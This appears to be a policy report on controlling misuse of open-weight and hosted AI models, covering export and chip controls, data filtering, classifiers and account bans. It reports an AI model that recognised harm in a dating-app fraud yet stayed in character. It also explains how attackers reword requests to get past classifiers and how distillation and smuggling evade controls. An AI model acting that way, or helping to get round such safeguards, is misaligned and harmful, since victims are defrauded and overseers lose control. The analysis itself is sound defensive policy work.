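Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and produced attacks on six recent Firefox releases. For about $1,000 of computing, it could build a web page that let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that someone would still have to lure victims to the page. Mozilla could give attackers less time by delivering fixes faster,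 without anyone having to control GLM-5.3.

### Hosts, repositories and hardware

Some people use open-weight models without downloading them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), far too many for an ordinary laptop, so many people will use it through a company that runs it for them. That company can check its customers, filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on open models, argues that firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act.

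In the scam-email example from the first section, 200 of the 1,000 attempts took place on downloaded models, where no classifier screened them. Suppose half of those moved to commercial hosts that did use one. If it blocked 90% of them and 30% of the blocked users gave up, it would prevent another 27 attempts, raising the share of harm avoided from about 22% to 24%. Classifiers at the main hosts are worth having, but a blocked criminal can look for a host without one or rent the chips directly.

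Repositories sometimes restrict access to a model. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. Doing this systematically would take a lot of work. By 2025 the site hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and many were altered versions of others. A moderator who removed GLM-5.3 would also have to find its altered versions, some of which have unrelated names.

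Hardware requirements slow the spread of the largest models but don't stop it for long. Toner observes that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Developers and volunteers also produce compressed versions of open-weight models that run on home computers, though these are usually somewhat less capable.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

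A developer can make an open-weight model safer, in a way that lasts after the weights are published, by removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge before training. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to add it themselves. Training the model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, where someone can recover it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested whether filtering a model's training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, even after further training. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which an automatic filter had removed text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological weapons and about as well on everything else. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training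 the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

The same experiments exposed a serious gap in filtering, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a novice who relies on the model for expertise more than a specialist who already has the documents. The models tested were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

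Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous and still have a model that helps with most medical questions. But writing an exploit mostly requires knowing how software works, and a model without that knowledge would be useless to programmers. As Moussouris argued about Fable 5, even testing a software fix can look like an attack.

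Data filtering also depends entirely on the developer's cooperation, and it has to happen before training. Nobody can apply it to GLM-5.3 now.

### Rules on publication

No one can control every copy of a model after its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai made modest use of the time before release. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Two weeks is enough time to find out that a model is dangerous, but hardly enough for others to respond.

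Governments could require a longer delay before a model's weights are published, or forbid publication if the model fails a test. They have fewer options once the weights are public. The European Commission can order a recall, for example, which could remove a model from its official page and from commercial hosts in Europe, but not from private computers.

China matters most here because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or API. This is nearly the reverse of Lutnick's order against Anthropic, which cut off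 foreign users of a hosted model.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would need a licence, but the procedure would be simplified. The ministry said its aims included preventing misuse, and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

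The exemption makes sense, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. American export law exempts published technology for similar reasons, and a short-lived US rule of January 2025 on exporting model weights did not cover published ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. China's draft would give Beijing one such chokepoint by letting it stop the next Kimi or GLM before publication. The simplified procedure suggests that Beijing does not intend to use this power often, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after the draft appeared.

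### Would restricting open weights backfire?

The argument in Washington has been about Chinese models that Americans can already download. After Moonshot was accused of copying Claude's abilities, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare also describes a push to make companies liable for hosting these models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

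Opponents of a ban make a good point that if the United States stopped its developers from publishing weights, Chinese developers could continue. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a leading model and may not be able to afford a hosted one, so they would build on Chinese models, as Just Security argues. Many countries also have few local alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs.

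Defenders would also lose a useful tool. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use leading US models to investigate, but their guardrails blocked its requests. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It was useful because its developer had no control over which requests were treated as suspicious.

Lambert, who writes about open models, also thinks the danger has been exaggerated. In early October he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had got out in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of harm. A run of severe software flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still mostly holds his view, but he says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

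His comparison is weaker than it looks, because defenders were better prepared when GLM-5.3 came out than they had been in April. They had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months, and large companies had repaired many of their own flaws. A quiet September is therefore partly evidence that the delay worked. A month is also a short time to judge a model that people can use for years.

Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea but denies that open models should be exempt from duties to reduce risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also look for a course between fully open and fully closed. This position is the better one, because the case against a ban is a weak argument against a duty to test a model, filter its training data or wait a few months. The model still comes out, and people in poorer countries still get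 it. A developer can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo a mistaken release. Jurisdiction remains a problem, though, because an American duty to wait would not delay a model published in Beijing.

How much delaying a release achieves depends on how soon another developer will publish a similar model. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, attackers would have had to wait about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding models with that level of hacking ability for longer would have required the agreement of both companies, or of the government that can regulate them both.

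## How far do controls on chips and computing power constrain existing systems?

The US government has some control over the chips that Moonshot and Z.ai use, though it can't decide when either company publishes a model. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted their export to China since October 2022. A chip shortage can delay a developer's next model by months, but it does much less to stop people from using a model that already exists.

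### Why governments try to control compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers. They can also count the operations used in training, which gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be.

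Chips are also much harder to copy than model weights. A million people can download a published model in a week, but a smuggler who gets 1,000 chips into China can't make more chips from them.

### What it takes to train a model and to run one

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are called active. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, because the algorithm must also work out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction.

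Training: 6 × 50 billion × 15 trillion = 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Producing one token: 2 × 50 billion = 10¹¹ operations

Tokens for the price of training: 4.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹¹ = 45 trillion

The computation used to train the model could also run it on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, training would take about 1,450 H100s three months. Chips are usually less efficient when running a model, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At 10% of full speed, each H100 would produce about 1,000 tokens a second. A full 100-million-token attack on AISI's simulated company network would then take one H100 about 28 hours, compared with roughly three million H100-hours for training.

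Chip controls limit how many copies of a model can run at once and delay its successor, but they seldom prevent someone from running a first copy. If a country lost half its chips, it could run half as many copies, each as capable as before. That would seriously set back a government that wanted AI to read all its citizens' messages, but it would hardly affect a hacker who needs one copy for a day.

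A shortage of compute can still make an existing model worse at hard problems. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers increasingly improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more compute for each answer. A shortage also forces developers to choose between serving current customers and training their next model. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the compute a model uses over its working life is generally within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it.

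### US controls on chip exports

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit within the American limits. When the 2022 rules stopped it from selling the A100 and H100 in China, it launched the A800 and H800 instead, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). By 2025, after further restrictions, the best chips it could export there were the H20, L20 and L2.

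The government then relaxed its position on Nvidia's more powerful H200 and similar chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer has to vet its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

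In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, which left it unclear for a year whether an older licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that data centres did not have to stop using the chips they already had. Export controls usually stop future shipments but let installed chips keep running.

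### Smuggled chips

The controls apply to sales, and investigators often find out much later where the chips went. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. An indictment in October 2026 accused the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers through the same two countries. In both cases investigators worked from shipping and payment records, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks to authorise chips.

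Estimates of how many restricted chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100s by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it put the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

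Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large fits the other evidence of smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traced shipments through South-East Asia and found Chinese universities among the buyers of restricted chips.

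If 660,000 H100s were a third of China's stock, the total was about two million. Training the example model takes 1,450 chips, less than 0.1 percent of that total. To prevent a first copy, the controls would have had to keep out nearly every chip and also stop China from making its own. The same conclusion holds for larger models. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which would take about 21,000 H100s for three months, or about 1 percent of the stock.

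The controls have probably been much better at limiting China's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the American company Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed also smuggled chips into China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute.

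This kind of rental was generally legal under the BIS opinions on cloud services that also cast doubt on the Fable 5 order. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that exemption by controlling the chips in the data centre (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

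Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

That limit is tight for training a leading model but loose for running an existing one. With the efficiencies assumed above, 760 H100s would take nearly six months to train the example model, but could produce about 66 billion tokens a day when running it, enough for more than 600 attacks of the length that AISI allowed. The rule counts the combined chips of data centres networked into one system, so a customer can't avoid it simply by splitting a training run between two buildings. Data centres that each run their own copy of a model would probably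 count separately.

Unlike the guidance in May, the rule also puts pressure on operators whose chips are already installed. A data centre that was providing significant compute to Chinese companies before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators who want to keep buying from Nvidia. By late November, some Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

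The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must identify who uses the chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Enforcement may depend partly on relations within the administration. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS normally writes such rules and has to enforce this one. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means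 for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that Congress could give the controls a firmer basis by passing that act.

### The effect on Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand and said it probably used them to train its models. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to that publication's request for comment. If Kratsios is right, the new rule targets the chips that Moonshot depends on.

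METR found that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading models would be able to handle tasks about three times as long by the end of the extra six-month wait. Open-weight models would fall further behind hosted ones unless another developer filled the gap.

However, the forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes that Moonshot loses all access. The rule still lets Moonshot rent smaller amounts, and Commerce can license larger ones. The effect of chip controls is also hard to isolate in Z.ai's case. The company did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned, but one source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could delay the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times as large.

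None of this affects the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, but slowing Moonshot down gives defenders more time to prepare for its next model.

### Training across many small sites

A developer short of legal data centre space could try to hide its chips by spreading them across several sites. The chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, over connections thousands of times faster than home broadband. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes so that the sites can average their results.

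Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated a wealthy developer that used these methods to avoid a regulator. In his main scenario, each site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s and an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. The developer had up to two years to finish.

| Training run (operations) | Rule or model at that level | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one efficient data centre |
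|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Cap in MIRI's proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

(SB 53, a California law of 2025, requires developers of models above its threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents.)

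The costs already account for the work that the developer loses by averaging results from so many sites. The last column also adjusts for the limited memory of small sites, which can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, since small models are cheaper to run afterwards, but in the largest case the model gets 51 times the efficient amount of text. A developer that spent $3.8 billion and kept 4,706 sites secret would get a model about as good as one trained in a normal data centre with a fifth of the compute.

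Secret training therefore looks cheap near the lowest threshold and very unattractive near the highest. It is also unproven at any of these levels, since the largest real run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of the smallest threshold. He extrapolated his main efficiency estimates far beyond the experiments behind them, which used smaller models and at most 16 copies. He is confident that developers could pass the thresholds but much less confident about the exact costs above 10²⁶ operations.

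Slower internet connections would hinder such a developer, but Rahman thinks regulators could not realistically impose them and expects encrypted traffic to be easy to disguise. He prefers a registry of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections, and limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered hardware.

Spreading out copies of an existing model is much easier, because the copies don't need to exchange anything. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters. On those chips, the example model could make about 14 attempts a day at AISI's simulated network. So even the strictest limit that Rahman tested would leave a small criminal group with enough computing power.

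### Controls built into the hardware

Some proposals would help governments find out where chips are and what they are doing. Ansari reviewed 20 of them and rated how close each was to working. Several can monitor use:

| Mechanism | What it involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | The provider reports how many chips a customer used and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Inspectors look for the steady, heavy electricity use of large training runs | Usable now for rough detection |
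| Workload classification | Software recognises training from patterns in power and network use | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Customer checks | The provider finds out who owns and runs the customer, and what it wants compute for | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Circuits count operations and can stop the chip at a licensed limit | Needs research and development |

Workload classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

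On-chip metering would be more precise. In one design, a manufacturer adds up to 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, and each block allows only as much computation as a licence permits. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would take up about half a percent of an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature.

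A simpler idea is to check where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Such checks could have exposed many of the smuggled chips years earlier. ABC News reports that a Senate bill would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips.

New hardware features would not affect chips that customers already own, though these will soon be a small part of the total. Epoch AI found that new AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for four years, today's chips would provide only about a fortieth of the world's AI compute, but they would still be more than enough to run today's models. Hardware controls could therefore become quite effective against large secret training runs in the 2030s and still not stop someone from running GLM-5.3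 on an old server.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Cloud companies can check their customers without new hardware. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud providers to count the chip-hours each customer uses. The provider would raise a warning when a customer reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. President Biden's order on AI, which is no longer in force, included identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

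Better records would help even if the government never refused a customer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without records of this kind, the United States can't know how China uses American compute or how companies get around the existing rules.

A customer can evade such a scheme by dividing its work among several providers, unless the providers compare records. The scheme also suits training much better than inference. The example model took about three million chip-hours to train, while one long hacking attempt takes 28 chip-hours. A threshold low enough to catch the hacker would also cover a huge number of students, start-ups and researchers, and the provider would still not know what any of them was doing unless somebody monitored their requests.

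### Why fixed thresholds lose their force

Developers learn to get the same results with less computing power. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two consequences. The "access effect" is that a given ability becomes cheaper to reach, so more people can train a model that has it. The "performance effect" is that the same amount of computing power produces a better model, so the richest developers' models also improve.

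Rahman uses estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, while a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute. Together they cut the cost of a given ability to about a quarter each year:

1 ÷ (3 × 1.37) ≈ 0.24

A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $24 million next year and $1.4 million in three years. An ability that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold in the EU AI Act, would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, so a developer could then reproduce it while staying well below the threshold.

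The performance effect partly makes up for this. The largest developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, so a rule that covers only them can still give early warning, though it can't contain the ability afterwards. Helen Toner reached much the same conclusion about using the lag to prepare.

Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, including many ordinary ones. One group of researchers has recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations. That would spare smaller developers some paperwork, but it would also exempt more models with abilities that only leading models once had.

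Thresholds based on training compute also miss the gains a model makes by reasoning for longer. In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can also classify a model based on its capabilities. Caputo suspects that officials will still rely on the threshold in practice, because a small office can use it to decide which models to examine. That would give compute more weight than Koessler and colleagues recommend, since they would use it as a first filter.

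### A treaty that caps training

MIRI argues that AI much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, and has proposed controlling chips to prevent anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

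People could keep using current AI. The example model (4.5 × 10²⁴ operations) and DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) would be illegal to train again but legal to run. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips were running old models or training new ones. At first they would need regular physical access, because the on-chip mechanisms that could replace inspectors are among the least developed in Ansari's survey. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments start tracking chips now and gather them in fewer data centres, so that inspectors would have fewer sites to check under a future treaty.

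A cap on training alone would not work for long. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, developers could match the example model within the 10²⁴ limit after about 16 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Rahman assumes that such a treaty would slow improvement to 50% a year, which would extend the 16 months to nearly four years. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because people can think of better algorithms without using chips.

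Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up useful AI, put commercial secrets at risk and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify those drawbacks. Whether it does depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is and whether governments could keep up the restrictions for decades. The treaty would do very little for someone mainly worried about hackers using GLM-5.3, because it leaves that model running by design.

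Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect that the next developer would catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere.

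## Does monitoring find and stop harmful use?

A company that hosts a model can often tell a hacker from a student because every request and answer passes through its servers, although it loses this view once people run downloaded copies. A cloud provider that counts chip-hours can't make that distinction. Monitoring can also find harmful use without stopping it. A filter that blocks an answer does both at once, but an investigator who reads last month's logs may uncover a fraud after the victims have lost their money.

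| Layer | When it acts | What the host can see | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | During the conversation | A single request or answer that looks harmful | That answer |
| Review of usage patterns | Hours to months later | Campaigns spread over many requests or accounts | Nothing, until someone acts on the findings |
| Account bans | After the host finds a violation | Nothing new | Further use through that account |
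| Reports to companies and governments | After an investigation | Nothing new | Whatever the recipient has the power to stop |

### Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic gave Fable 5 several defences, so that an attacker who got past one would meet another. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers, and analysed usage afterwards for signs of misuse. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

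The classifiers check both what a user asks and what the model produces. Deciding which requests to block is hard. Fixing a broken web page is harmless and building a chain of exploits is clearly dangerous, but searching a program for security flaws is ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do it. Anthropic set the classifiers to block dangerous and ambiguous requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless.

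The margin catches some harmful requests that look more innocent than they are. It also limits the effect of weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes a classifier slightly too lenient may unlock only requests inside the margin, most of which are harmless. An attacker who wants a chain of exploits has to fool the classifier much more thoroughly. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users.

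Anthropic believes the jailbreak behind the June suspension breached only the margin of its safeguards, but it still trained the new classifier, which stops that technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually means a weaker answer instead of none.

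The 99% figure comes from the developer and covers one known technique. It doesn't measure how often the classifiers would catch a method that nobody has reported, which is harder to determine. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, but the public knows of its favourable verdict only from Anthropic.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. In June, the company and the government disagreed largely about how far a jailbreak took users beyond existing tools, and with an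 agreed scale they would at least have known what to test.

### Rare harm among millions of harmless requests

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that a host receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers are illustrative.)

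Harmful requests stopped: 0.99 × 100 = 99

Harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

Share of flags that are correct: 99 ÷ 100,098 ≈ 0.1%

The classifier stops nearly all the harmful requests, but only about one flag in a thousand is correct. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only sends the user to an older model, but it would be disastrous if every flag led to a ban or a call to the police. A person could not easily check the flags by hand either, because at one minute each they would take almost 1,700 hours.

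A host can narrow down the flags in stages. If a slower, more expensive classifier with the same error rates reviewed the 100,000 flagged requests, it would keep about 98 of the harmful ones and 1,000 of the harmless ones, which a person could read in about 18 hours. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but in practice the second will often misclassify the same requests as the first.

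With a wider safety margin, the host blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If it accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless requests to catch 99.9% of harmful ones, it stops about one more harmful request and blocks 400,000 more harmless ones. That would be absurd if the harmful requests were for scam emails, but it could be reasonable if the extra request might have helped someone shut down a power grid.

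These figures are per request, and an attacker can send more than one. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the host closed the account after ten tries, the chance would fall to about 10%. Classifiers and bans therefore work much better together than separately, provided the attacker can't open another account.

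### Harm that no single request reveals

A request to scan a server for weaknesses doesn't show whether the user owns the server. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company looks at many prompts and answers together for this reason, and because any model can be jailbroken. He said the company found a Chinese operation this way, with classifiers flagging suspicious activity and investigators using Claude to help examine it.

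Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that a filter on single messages could hardly have detected. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where the user was seriously ill or distressed, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

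Harmful use is hard to identify in biology because the same work can serve medicine or cause deaths. In two of the report's cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic's biology classifier allowed nearly all of this work because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company banned the accounts in May, but for getting around its ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can determine an expert's intentions from such requests, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology abilities is to vet the users.

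The classifiers did better against a researcher planning work that could make a bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. They block such material on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is the company's own estimate, but it fits what those models can do. A block can therefore reduce harm even when the user finds a substitute.

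### Bans and reports

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, according to the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Bans rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose from about 3% of appeals to 11%. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned faster, or it may have judged appeals more generously. Most banned users never appeal, so the reversals probably undercount the mistakes.

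The number of bans is a poor measure of how much harm they prevented. Banning a dangerous criminal and banning a reseller's throwaway account each count as one, and resellers open accounts by the thousand. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning as training data for its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than nine times the total it had attributed to three other Chinese developers in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the bans hadn't ended distillation.

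Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and close them together. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can also require the owner to verify their identity.

Classifiers seem to have worked better than bans when Z.ai tried to collect Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on Fable because the safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits when it was released, so blocking Z.ai at one model did not keep the skill out of its next open-weight release.

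Where the host has no power to stop harmful use, reporting it to someone else can work. In the dating case, Anthropic gave its findings to the AI companies whose models had supplied pictures and suggested replies. It also told Apple and Google, which can remove an app from their stores regardless of which model it uses.

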